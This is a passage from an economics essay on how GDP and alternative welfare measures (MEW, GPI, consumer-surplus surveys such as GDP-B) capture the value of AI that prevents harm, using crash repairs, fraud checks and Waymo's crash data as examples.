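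They also warn that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on AI fraud checks, and a year later the same money buys 16 times as many. A statistician using their price index would multiply the AI supplier's real output by 16, but the bank's real inputs would rise by the same amount, leaving GDP unchanged. If the first year's checks already caught 90% of the fraud, the extra ones can catch at most the remaining 10%. GDP will rise if the extra checks also free the bank's investigators for other work, but by no more than the investigators produce there.

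## The view that defensive spending should be subtracted

When there are fewer car crashes, GDP first falls because households buy fewer repairs, then rises as the mechanics produce other things. Some economists would avoid the initial fall by leaving repairs out of the total. A drop in defensive spending would then never lower the total, and everything the freed workers went on to produce would add to it.

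Kuznets warned in 1934 against treating national income as a measure of welfare. In the 1940s and early 1950s, he argued that production depends on internal order, national security and a working legal system, so the money spent on them is a cost of production. He proposed counting public services that people use directly, such as schools and parks, and leaving out most spending on armies, police and courts. The US Department of Commerce instead counted all government purchases of goods and services as final output.

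Suppose AI cameras let a town replace one police officer with a teacher on the same pay. GDP stays the same because it counts both at cost. Kuznets's rule treats the officer as a cost, like a warehouse's security guard, and the teacher as output, so under that rule national income rises by the teacher's salary.

### The Measure of Economic Welfare

The Yale economists Nordhaus and Tobin (1972), in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, turned the idea into figures for the United States. Their Measure of Economic Welfare (MEW) rearranges the national accounts to estimate what households consume, in a broad sense. It adds leisure, unpaid work and the services of durable goods and public buildings. It deducts a charge for the unpleasantness of city life, which they inferred from the extra pay that keeps people in crowded places. It also removes three groups of spending that the accounts treat as final:

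- "regrettables", which are national defence, space research, international affairs and veterans' services
- public services that support production, such as general government, sanitation and civilian safety
- household spending on personal business, such as bank charges, and one-fifth of household transport spending, which stands for the cost of commuting

Crash repairs have no entry of their own.

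Nordhaus and Tobin removed defence from their measure of welfare because no reasonable country buys it for its own sake, and nobody would miss it if there were no risk of war. They also argued that defence spending measures effort rather than security. It rose from $0.5 billion in 1929 to $50 billion in 1965, and the country was plainly not a hundred times safer. They accepted that people facing a threat may well be better off with an army than without one, but thought a welfare measure should show that the threat had grown. By the same logic, a disarmament agreement that raised consumption by 10% would matter as much as a new industrial process that did the same. An AI system that halves crashes could similarly raise welfare by freeing money now spent on protection against them.

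When the Second World War ended, regrettable spending fell from $139.7 billion in 1945 to $14.4 billion in 1947, in 1958 prices. Over the same period, net national product, a measure similar to NDP, fell by 15% per head. Sustainable MEW, the consumption that the country could keep up while investing enough for the future, rose by 16% per head. Most of that rise came from investment, as factories went back to civilian work. Actual consumption, on the same broad definition, rose by only 1.5%.

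From 1929 to 1965 MEW grew by 1.1% a year per head and net national product by 1.7%. Defensive spending explains only part of the gap. Nordhaus and Tobin estimated that it rose from 8% to 16% of gross national product, and deducting it alone from their net national product figures lowers growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Leisure mattered more, because it made up half of MEW in 1965. MEW grew by about 0.5% a year per head if an hour of leisure or unpaid work was worth no more in 1965 than in 1929, and by about 2.3% if both gained value as fast as wages.

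### The Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare and the Genuine Progress Indicator

Herman Daly and John Cobb extended the approach in 1989 with the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW), which also deducts environmental damage and a penalty for inequality. The Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) followed in 1995 and differs in only a few components, according to Dallinger, Van Eynde and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare*. A recent version of the index is:

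ISEW = individual consumption + unpaid work + undeclared work + non-defensive public consumption − defensive private spending − losses from inequality − environmental damage

This version comes from *The Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare for the EU27 and beyond* (Soupart and Bleys, 2024), which includes the costs of road accidents in defensive private spending.

Hawaii's Department of Business, Economic Development and Tourism (DBEDT) publishes an official GPI. The formula in DBEDT's *Calculating HI GPI* amounts to:

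GPI = (household spending − defensive spending − household investment − durable goods) × inequality adjustment + public services + services from capital − social costs − pollution − depletion of natural resources

"Capital" here covers skills, social ties and protected nature as well as roads and appliances. DBEDT's *Social Costs* describes each social cost, including crashes, crime and commuting. The crash figure can include property damage, lost household production and delays to other drivers. DBEDT estimates the cost of crime using US Department of Justice figures for each type of offence, which include trauma and fear. Commuting costs include fares, the cost of running a car and the value of travel time.

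A family's crash therefore enters the index twice. The $4,000 repair is added as household spending, and the social cost of the crash, which includes $4,000 of property damage and the delay it caused, is deducted. The repair roughly cancels out, and the delay remains as a loss.

Hawaii's GPI was $84.97 billion in 2024, up 2.6% from 2023, according to DBEDT's *Hawaiʻi’s Genuine Progress Indicator (HI GPI)*, updated in July 2026. It has grown by about 1.9% a year since 2000. Other series are less current. The Maryland Department of Natural Resources' *Maryland Genuine Progress Indicator* reports a rise of $7 billion, or 4%, from 2018 to 2019, almost the same as the growth in the state's output. Soupart and Bleys's figures stop in 2020, and the University of Vermont's *Genuine Economic Progress in the United States* covers all 50 states but uses data for 2011.

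These totals are too broad to reflect most of what AI prevents. Dallinger and colleagues modelled the index for Spain, using the version that counts only benefits and costs felt at the time. Individual consumption made up 48% of the combined size of that version's components in 2020. In their simulations the index mostly rose because rising productivity raised consumption, and the deductions had little influence on its path. Even if a state halved its crashes, its GPI could still move mainly with household spending.

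### Crash repairs in the 1,000-worker economy

The method is easier to judge when applied to a single harm. In the economy of 1,000 workers, AI halves the number of crashes and 25 mechanics have no repairs left to do. The table subtracts household repairs from GDP and leaves out the cost of the AI.

| | Households own the vehicles: before | After, mechanics redeployed | After, mechanics idle | Firms own the vehicles: before | After, mechanics redeployed | After, mechanics idle |
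|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 975 | 950 | 975 | 950 |
| Household repairs | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GDP minus household repairs | 950 | 975 | 950 | 950 | 975 | 950 |

The bottom row equals the number of things people want for their own sake, whoever owns the vehicles. If the mechanics find other work, the adjusted total rises by 2.6% in both economies. If they stay idle, people have as many meals and haircuts as before, so the adjusted total stays at 950, even in the household economy, where GDP falls. The adjusted total does not count the mechanics' lost wages as a loss to the country, although their 25 households are worse off.

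The deduction should cover only spending that GDP includes. GDP already leaves out delivery firms' repairs, so if the statistician's crash costs cover vans as well as family cars, subtracting them from the delivery economy's GDP deducts the van repairs twice. The adjusted total then rises by 50, from 900 to 950, when people have only 25 more of the things they want.

Spending on prevention also has to be subtracted. If ten of the former mechanics supply the AI to households by subscription, people have 965 units of things they want. Subtracting only the repairs gives 975, and subtracting both gives the correct 965. A subscription is easy to subtract because it has its own bill, but automatic braking is much harder because its price is part of the price of the car.

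### Food against hunger, heating against cold

Almost any purchase defends against something. Food defends against hunger, heating against cold and a roof against rain. If statisticians subtracted everything people buy to avoid discomfort, hardly anything would remain, and if they subtracted less, they would have to decide which purchases count as defensive. Nordhaus and Tobin raised the problem themselves, writing, "Maybe all our wants are just regrettable necessities," and adding that the net product would then be zero by definition.

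The lists of what to subtract vary a great deal in practice. According to DBEDT's *HI GPI Economic Indicators*, Hawaii deducts some food and alcohol, tobacco, insurance and financial services, medical and legal services, and wasted food and energy. DBEDT reasons that such spending has no effect on welfare or a negative one. That is hard to accept for an operation that lets a crash victim walk again. Nordhaus and Tobin instead treated medical care as an investment that pays off in higher earnings, so a retired crash victim's new hip adds nothing to their measure.

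| Item | GDP | MEW | Hawaii's GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National defence | Counts | Deducts | Leaves out |
| Medical care | Counts | Treats as investment | Deducts |
| Commuting | Counts fares and running costs | Deducts one-fifth of transport spending | Deducts money and time |
| Crash repairs to a family car | Counts | No separate deduction | Deducts the damage |
| Fear of crime | Leaves out | Leaves out | Deducts an estimate |

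One reply is to compare spending with what people would need under normal conditions. Nordhaus and Tobin applied a version of this test to defence when they asked what a country with no risk of war would buy. People need crash repairs only when their car is damaged, so those repairs are clearly defensive. Food still counts because hunger is part of ordinary life and people also enjoy eating. Heating falls between the two. In the United Nations' example of a severe winter, the test would count the fuel needed in an ordinary winter and subtract the extra.

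Someone still has to decide what is normal. For measuring a change, though, the choice matters less than it seems:

adjusted output = GDP − (R − R₀)

R is spending on repairs and R₀ is the amount in a normal year. If normal means no crashes, R₀ is 0 and adjusted output in the household economy rises from 950 to 975. If normal means the old crash rate, R₀ is 50 and adjusted output rises from 1,000 to 1,025. The gain is 25 either way, and it disappears only if statisticians later lower R₀. Once drivers are used to safer roads, for example, an agency might lower R₀ from 50 to 25, and adjusted output would be 1,000 both before and after the AI.

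A fixed baseline doesn't determine which kinds of spending to subtract. If an AI thermostat keeps a house just as warm for $300 less a year, the family has $300 more to spend on other things. The adjusted total rises by $300 if heating is subtracted and stays the same if it isn't, although the family gains the same amount either way.

Supporters can also point out that the present boundary is no more principled, since GDP excludes repairs to a baker's van but counts the same repairs to a family car. Excluding both would at least treat the same work alike. This is a good argument for a consistent rule on repairs, but a weaker one for deducting all medical care.

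Economists also disagree about whether an adjusted total should replace GDP. Van den Bergh (2026), in *‘Beyond GDP’ Requires Replacement, Not Just Additional Metrics*, wants a measure like the ISEW or GPI to do so. He argues that adding indicators has never reduced GDP's political influence, and that people would adopt a corrected GDP most easily because it is also a single sum of money that they can read as income. He quotes a United Nations expert group that disagrees: "We are not recommending the replacement of GDP". Van de Ven objects that pricing everything people value can devalue it. Dallinger and colleagues report that researchers have revised the ISEW so often that its competing versions are hard to compare. Van den Bergh accepts that corrected measures are imperfect but thinks they are far better than GDP.

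He sees an advantage in combining income and safety in one total, since the trade-off between them is then made automatically. This is also a drawback for measuring AI that prevents harm, because a reader who sees the GPI rise by 2% cannot tell whether roads became safer or households spent more.

### Pain, deaths and neglected repairs

Even a perfect list of defensive spending would leave out the harm itself. Suppose AI halves repairs in two economies and the mechanics find other work. In one economy, the AI prevents serious collisions, and deaths fall from ten a year to five. In the other, it prevents only scrapes in car parks, and deaths stay at ten. GDP minus household repairs is 975 in both economies.

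The adjusted total can also rise by the same amount whether repairs fall because there are fewer crashes or because damaged cars go unrepaired. If an insurer's AI system wrongly refused half of all claims and owners drove dented cars, 25 mechanics could again move to other jobs, and the total would again rise from 950 to 975, even though nobody was safer and many cars were in worse condition.

The adjusted total can also fall when people make a worthwhile purchase. If supplying the AI takes 40 workers, the total falls from 950 to 935, although households might gladly give up those 15 units to halve their risk of injury. For this group of goods, subtraction counts the cost of protection as a loss and leaves out its value.

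The free washing-machine app is worth $500 a year to each household. If the repairers find other work, GDP minus repair spending rises from $39,600 to $40,000, a gain of only $400, so this measure misses a fifth of the app's value. For a car that prevents deaths, it could easily miss most of the value.

An index can add an estimate of the harm, as Hawaii's does with fear of crime. The crash costs that DBEDT names are mainly material. To include deaths fully, an index would need a price for them, such as the value of a statistical life.

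### Counting "bads" where firms produce them

Economists often price a harm by asking what consumers would pay to be rid of it, and look to what people buy for the answer. For pollution this cannot work completely, as Diewert and Fox (2026), in *Environmental Bads*, show with a short model. A household's well-being is:

u = f(x, b)

Here x is the goods the household buys and b is the "bads" it suffers, such as smog. The household chooses x within its budget but cannot choose b. Suppose its well-being is meals + 2 × haircuts − c × smog. It buys the same meals and haircuts whether c is 1 or 100, because nothing it buys changes the smog, so we cannot infer c from its purchases. With other preferences, purchases may give some information about the cost of smog, for example if smog leads people to eat out less, but purchases alone cannot reveal the full cost.

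This also weakens a well-known defence of net output as a welfare measure. Martin Weitzman argued in 1976 that net national product represents the value of future consumption. His result assumes that people choose their consumption and investment, an assumption that fails for harms such as smog, which people don't choose to breathe.

Diewert and Fox turn to the firms that produce the bads and describe three ways of treating them:

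- With no tax on pollution, statisticians estimate separately how much each input creates. The firm's costs ignore it.
- With a tax, and a fixed amount of pollution per unit of input, the tax works like a higher input price. If a litre of diesel costs $1.50 and emits 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide, a tax of $0.10 per kg makes the effective price $1.77.
- Statisticians can also treat the pollution as if it were an input with the tax as its price. They then need only the quantity of pollution and the tax rate.

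They conclude that the best way to organise the figures is to subtract bads from output:

net output = value of goods − tax rate × quantity of bads

A haulier with $1 million of sales and 1,000 tonnes of taxed emissions at $50 a tonne has a net output of $950,000 on this measure, before other inputs. If AI route planning cuts emissions to 800 tonnes, net output rises to $960,000. Diewert and Fox acknowledge that this covers only the supply side. It leaves out how consumers weigh cleaner air against other things and how much good the government does with the tax revenue. If the tax is too low, the pollution counts for too little.

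Their argument concerns only pollution, but part of it also applies to crashes. A delivery firm's vans cause injuries as a by-product of driving, and police and insurers record many of them. What the firm must pay to the people it injures could take the place of the tax. The calculation should leave out repairs to the firm's own vans, because value added already excludes them.

Most family driving doesn't fit the smog model, because the national accounts treat it as consumption rather than production. Families also choose some of their own risk when they buy a car, so their choices can reveal something about how much they value their own safety, which the model rules out. The model applies better to a pedestrian, who has no say in which braking system a stranger buys.

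AI creates another difficulty for productivity figures. Folding the tax into input prices requires the ratio of bads to inputs to stay fixed over time, as it nearly does for carbon dioxide and diesel. Automatic braking reduces the number of crashes per mile driven, so a statistician would have to treat crashes as an input and count them each year.

Fraud fits this approach worst, because criminals commit it deliberately, report no inputs and pay no tax on it. Where the law makes a bank refund its customers, the refund could be treated as the price and the bank as the producer. But the stolen money is still in the economy, so subtracting all of it from output would treat $500 taken from a cardholder like $500 of goods lost in a fire. The loss to the country is the time, worry and checking that the fraud causes, which the refund doesn't measure.

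## The view that benefits should be measured directly

A fraud victim's lost time and worry don't appear on any bill, so subtracting bills can't measure them. Some economists would instead measure consumer surplus, the difference between what a good or service is worth to people and what they pay for it, and publish that figure beside GDP.

Suppose five households could use an app that warns them about scam messages, and would pay at most $90, $60, $40, $20 and $5 for a year of it. If the app costs $30, three of them buy it. GDP includes the $90 they spend, and their surplus is $60 + $30 + $10, or $100. If the developer then makes the app free, all five households use it. Spending on the app falls to zero and the surplus rises to $215. Of the extra $115, $90 is money the three buyers can now spend on other things, and $25 goes to the two new users.

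A demand curve shows how many households would buy the app at each price, and the surplus is the area under the curve and above the price. For goods that people buy, economists can estimate part of the curve from how sales change when prices change. A free app has only one price, zero, so they have to construct the curve by making people offers.

### Paying for a good and giving it up

An economist can ask people the most they would pay to get something (willingness to pay) or the least they would take to give it up (willingness to accept, or WTA). The answers can differ a great deal. A pensioner with $800 in savings can't pay more than $800 for a hearing aid, but she might refuse $5,000 to part with one she already has.

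Willingness to accept (WTA) suits chatbots, which people already use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that WTA is already net of the subscription fee, because someone who gives up a service stops paying for it. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month would give up the service for $70 a month, it is worth $90 a month to him and his surplus is $70. Willingness to pay is more natural for protection that people don't yet have, such as a braking system on their next car. A WTA figure for chatbots therefore isn't directly comparable with a willingness-to-pay figure for brakes.

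### Adding the surplus to GDP

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, propose a companion to GDP that includes the benefits of new and free goods, which is what the B stands for. Like the expanded GDP of Hulten and Nakamura, it keeps the official total and adds an estimate of value to it. The simpler of its two versions asks how much income people would need to live as well without the free good:

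total income = GDP + compensation for losing the free good

real growth = growth in total income ÷ growth in prices

The main example is Facebook, whose value Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) estimated by experiment in a draft of *GDP-B*. They offered 2,885 American users between $1 and $1,000 to give it up for a month. They carried out the choice of one participant in every 200 and checked that anyone they paid stayed off the site for 30 days. The median user wanted $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Across 202 million users, that is $102 billion, which raises total income in 2017 from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. Including it also raises real growth since 2003, the year before Facebook's launch, from 28.8% to 29.5%, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

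The other version follows the standard theory of welfare change and adds the surplus itself. It requires a reservation price for 2003, the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook, and the result depends heavily on that guess. Official real growth was 1.83% a year.

| How the reservation price was set | Reservation price, a year | Annual growth including Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the median valuation | $780 | 1.84% |
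| Straight line through the offers from $10 to $100 | $2,152 | 1.91% |
| Straight line through all the offers | $8,126 | 2.20% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the middle row because a few odd answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers can shift the line a lot. Their reasoning is sensible, but Facebook's contribution before rounding is about twenty times as large in the last row as in the first.

A national accountant might object that this treats goods unequally. GDP values bread at its price, although hungry people would pay far more, so adding surplus for Facebook but not for bread overstates Facebook's importance. This is a strong objection to comparing levels, such as the claim that chatbots are worth more than some industry's output. It matters less for growth, since a surplus on bread that hasn't changed since 2003 adds nothing to growth after 2003.

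Another objection is that GDP already includes the advertising that pays for free services. *GDP-B* replies that advertisers pay for the number of views, regardless of how much each viewer benefits.

The paper's smartphone camera example is closer to an avoided repair. Suppose people used to buy a phone and a $200 camera, and now get an equally good camera in a phone that costs no more than the old one. Each buyer's surplus rises by $200, while the camera spending counted in GDP falls by $200. As with crash repairs, total GDP falls only if people don't spend the $200 on something else.

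### What generative AI is worth to its users

In the largest application of the method to AI, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American AI users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a single sum drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

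One answer says little about one person, but the share who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a logit model to the answers:

probability of accepting $p = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and ln p is the natural logarithm of the offer. The median WTA is the sum that half of users would accept, which works out at exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from $0 up to the top offer of $500. The annual total is then:

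consumer surplus = mean WTA × number of users × 12

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA for a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA for a month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Share of adults using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus for a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The share of adults comes from separate surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming. About $31 billion of the $56 billion increase comes from higher valuations and $19 billion from new users, with the rest due to both together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came from new users.

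People still cite an earlier figure of $97 billion for 2024. Collis and Brynjolfsson gave it in a Wall Street Journal article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis calculates it as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts it at about 0.33% of US GDP.

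The $97 billion estimate and the July 2025 estimate of $116 billion both use $98 and differ only in the number of users, 40% of adults in the first and 48% in the second. The increase is therefore no evidence that users came to value AI more. The date of the $98 survey is also unclear. Collis's slides place it at the end of 2024, but the 2026 paper assigns $98 to July 2025, and the only December 2024 survey it mentions is a smaller one with a median of $0.52.

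### A few users account for most of the total

In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about the price of lunch, but the mean amount users required was nearly eleven times the median. The published mean and median are enough to recover the fitted curve, which has an α of about −1.0 and a β of about 0.41.

| Offer for one month | Share refusing, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
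| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The $172 billion estimate depends on the choice to cap the curve at $500 as well as on people's answers. About 70% of the $124.50 mean comes from the part of the curve above $100. The same curve would have given a mean of about $39 and a total of $53 billion with a cap of $100, or about $202 and $279 billion with a cap of $1,000. Without a cap, the mean would be infinite because the curve falls so slowly.

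Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500, and some of them would presumably have refused more. This is a fair point about those respondents, but the fitted curve puts that share at 18%, so the model seems to overstate demand at the top, where most of the value lies.

The choice between mean and median matters even more. The researchers used the median for Facebook so that extreme answers wouldn't distort the result, but they used the mean for AI. Applying the median to AI in the same way gives about $4 billion for July 2025 and $16 billion for March 2026. The mean is the right figure for a national total, because the total is the sum of everyone's surplus and a few people may really gain a great deal. But the median better describes the typical user, so we can't conclude from the $172 billion that Americans in general would badly miss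 AI.

### Hypothetical answers

Nobody in the AI surveys received any money or gave anything up. For Facebook, the researchers collected both hypothetical and real-money valuations, and according to Collis the real-money valuations were 3.5 times as high. If the same held for AI, the estimated total would be far too low. But a result for one social network may not carry over to AI, and a real-money test would be difficult to run. Researchers could see whether someone had logged in to Facebook, but they can't easily check that a person has avoided every chatbot for a month, because search engines and phones include them too.

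Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that hypothetical answers may be biased, but argue that the bias should be similar in each survey, which makes the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level. They also think that anonymity reduces the pressure to give respectable answers. That pressure can be strong for some uses. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, surveyed 1,989 people and concluded that stigma lowered stated demand for AI companions. Their estimate of the surplus from a free romantic companion became positive only after they corrected for stigma.

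The wording leaves some doubt about what people thought they were giving up. The paper's text uses "all AI tools", but the questionnaire it reproduces uses "any AI tool". A respondent who took this to mean one tool of her choice could accept $1 to give up ChatGPT, since she could switch to Gemini.

The estimate also depends on the length of the ban. The researchers multiply a month's value by 12 and suggest that users might value a whole year of AI access at more than that. In hypothetical experiments in the *GDP-B* draft, however, people valued a year of Facebook access at closer to ten times a month's. Multiplying by ten instead would cut the March 2026 total to $144 billion.

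The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers matched the sample to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity but not by education, and 56% had at least a bachelor's degree. People who take online surveys may also be keener on technology than most. The survey covers only AI users and the number of users comes from another source, so an unrepresentative sample would not distort the number of users, but it could distort how much they value AI. If Prolific's AI users use AI more than other AI users do, the mean valuation is too high, since regular users had median valuations $36.90 above those of infrequent users.

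Other evidence gives mixed support for stated values. *LifeVal* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help with everyday tasks, and compared the ranking with household spending and the wages of people who do similar work. For legal services, for example, it used spending on legal fees and lawyers' pay. These market measures explained only about 40% of the variation in the answers. The paper interprets this to mean that willingness to pay captures something that spending and wages don't, but careless answers would also produce a loose fit.

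Behaviour is harder to fake than self-reports. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict who would find it useful, then compared households by that prediction. Adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold (roughly 150 log points). Households used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks, such as job searches and research, but the time they spent on those tasks didn't change.

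The study estimates that productive online tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient. The data don't include direct observations of the tasks, so the estimate relies on a model of how households divide their time. The data also leave out phones. The study doesn't put a dollar value on the gain, but its results suggest that users gained something substantial that GDP leaves out, without relying on a survey of how much money people would accept to give up AI.

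### Value that GDP already includes

Nearly half of the respondents (48.6%) use generative AI for work, and on average respondents thought it supported about 20% of their work. Some of the value they report may already be in GDP. For example, a freelance translator who earns an extra $300 a month because of AI will refuse $250 to give it up for a month. Her extra earnings count in GDP, so adding her surplus of $250 or more would count most of the same gain again. The surplus formula doesn't deduct this overlap. An extra question that asked people to imagine they could still use AI at work would separate the value of AI at work from its value elsewhere.

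Avoided purchases are easier to count correctly. Suppose a chatbot replaces a $60 tutor and the family spends the $60 on a restaurant meal. GDP stays the same, but the family has both the tutoring and the meal, so its $60 of surplus is a real gain beyond GDP. Counting the restaurant's extra $60 as a further gain would be a mistake, because the tutor has lost the same amount. HSBC's *The billions of AI consumer surplus* predicts that money saved this way will move to entertainment, clothing and eating out. It also makes a back-of-the-envelope projection that the US surplus could reach $250 billion in 2027, or 0.8% of GDP.

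### Who gets the gains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with worldwide consumer spending on generative AI, which was about $14.2 billion in 2025, so users seem to get most of the value. They cite the economist William Nordhaus, who reached a similar conclusion about earlier technologies.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) used data on US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to measure how far profit margins rose when productivity grew faster. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation in its first year, and that imitators then eroded that share by roughly 20% a year. Over an innovation's whole life, innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit to society, with estimates from 1.3% to 3.3%. Most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices.

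This supports the idea that revenue is a poor guide to value, but the comparison with AI is imprecise. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return, while $14.2 billion is revenue, before AI companies pay for chips and electricity.

His result also does not show that benefits are missing from GDP. He started from measured productivity growth, so the gains he divided between firms and consumers were already in real output. Consumers can receive 98% of an innovation's value even when official statistics fully record that value.

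### Harm that users don't notice

The AI surveys measure how much users value chatbots, so they capture avoided harm only as far as users notice it and think of it when they answer. If a chatbot tells a man that a message from his bank is fake, he may remember this and refuse $50 to give up the chatbot. If a chatbot persuades a woman to see a doctor and she avoids a stroke, she doesn't know that she would have had one, so her answer will reflect only what she thinks the advice was worth.

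Most AI that prevents harm works without people choosing to use it. A bank's software blocks a stolen card before the customer hears of it, and a hospital's software catches a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. A survey respondent asked about ChatGPT has no reason to think of either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly say that their estimate could be too low because people may overlook AI inside customer service and search engines. The omitted value from banks and hospitals could be much larger than the value the survey captures, but the survey doesn't measure it.

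Survey respondents also report only what a product is worth to them. If automatic braking prevents $1,000 a year of expected harm, and $300 of that would have fallen on people outside the car, a survey of drivers can measure at most $700 of the benefit unless the drivers also value the safety of strangers.

Measured surplus leaves out harm to others in the same way. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write convincing scam messages might refuse $500 to give it up. His refusal would add to the surplus, but his victims' losses wouldn't reduce it. Some ordinary uses have a weaker form of this problem. A job applicant may value AI mainly because rival applicants use it. Each applicant would then refuse to give it up alone, but none would lose much if they all stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out effects on third parties and isn't a full account of welfare.

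### Asking about safety or fraud protection

The method can be adapted to prevention by changing the survey question. Asking customers to give up their bank would measure the value of banking. To measure the value of the bank's AI fraud checks, researchers would need to tell customers what the checks achieve and ask them to imagine keeping the same account without those checks.

Suppose the checks cut the number of customers who lose money to fraud each year from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and the average loss is $1,500. The checks then save the average customer $4.50 a year. If customers wanted $30 a year to go without them, the other $25.50 might be the value of avoiding worry and hours on the phone, or it might mean that people struggle to think about a risk of 3 in 1,000. Researchers could test this by telling another group that the checks cut the number of victims only from 5 to 3.5 in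 1,000. If that group also wanted $30, the answers would reflect a general liking for protection and would be useless for measuring how much protection AI provides.

The survey would also have to specify who bears the loss. A customer who knows the bank will refund her $1,500 will value only her time and worry, so researchers could add the bank's saving as a separate benefit. If she expects to lose the $1,500 herself, her answer already includes it.

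To measure benefits to strangers, researchers could ask residents whether they would vote for a small tax to put automatic braking on every car in their town. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life in a similar way, from what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death.

Experiments can use real money if they offer protection instead of taking it away. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of several AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its price got the subscription at that price. Since the bid didn't affect the price, participants had no reason to bid anything but their true value. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a similar auction, in which people bid part of a fixed sum for the chance to use an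 AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. A bank could sell scam alerts this way, although the bids would again reflect only the protection customers believed they were getting.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a choice experiment on AI subscriptions that comes close to what a study of protection would need. Each respondent chose six times between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether staff read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed a plan's appeal, and dividing that by the effect of a one-dollar price increase gave the feature's dollar value. For example, if staff reading conversations put people off as much as an extra $4 a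 month, keeping staff from reading them is worth $4 a month.

A fraud version could replace the privacy features with the yearly chance of a loss, the refund terms and the number of genuine payments the bank blocks. Blocked payments belong on the list because some customers would rather accept a slightly higher risk of fraud than have their card declined at the supermarket.

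## Driverless cars: what avoided crashes are worth and how much reaches GDP

Driverless cars are the best-measured case of AI preventing harm. Police and hospitals record crashes, researchers can compare crash rates with and without an AI driver, and the US government publishes official costs for each kind of injury. Blocked fraud is harder to value through surveys because bank customers rarely know how many frauds their bank's software has stopped.

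### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a taxi service with no driver in the car. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes avoided |
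|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The count includes every crash, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars avoided the most injury crashes at junctions, where they had 15, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The smallest percentage reduction was in rear-end collisions, where they had 88, compared with 169 expected.

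Waymo's analysts build the human benchmark from police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes and passenger-vehicle miles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for Waymo, which records only its own cars' miles.

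The analysts then raise human drivers' injury-crash rate, because police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, according to a national estimate, whereas Waymo must report all of its own to the federal government. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes than quiet ones.

Both adjustments are reasonable, and both greatly affect the estimate. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, and the number of avoided injury crashes would be about 510 instead of 841. The location weighting matters most in San Francisco, which accounts for about 500 of the 841. The benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

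### The insurers' research institute checks the figures

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, adjusted the driverless figures instead of the human ones. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed any driverless crash that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

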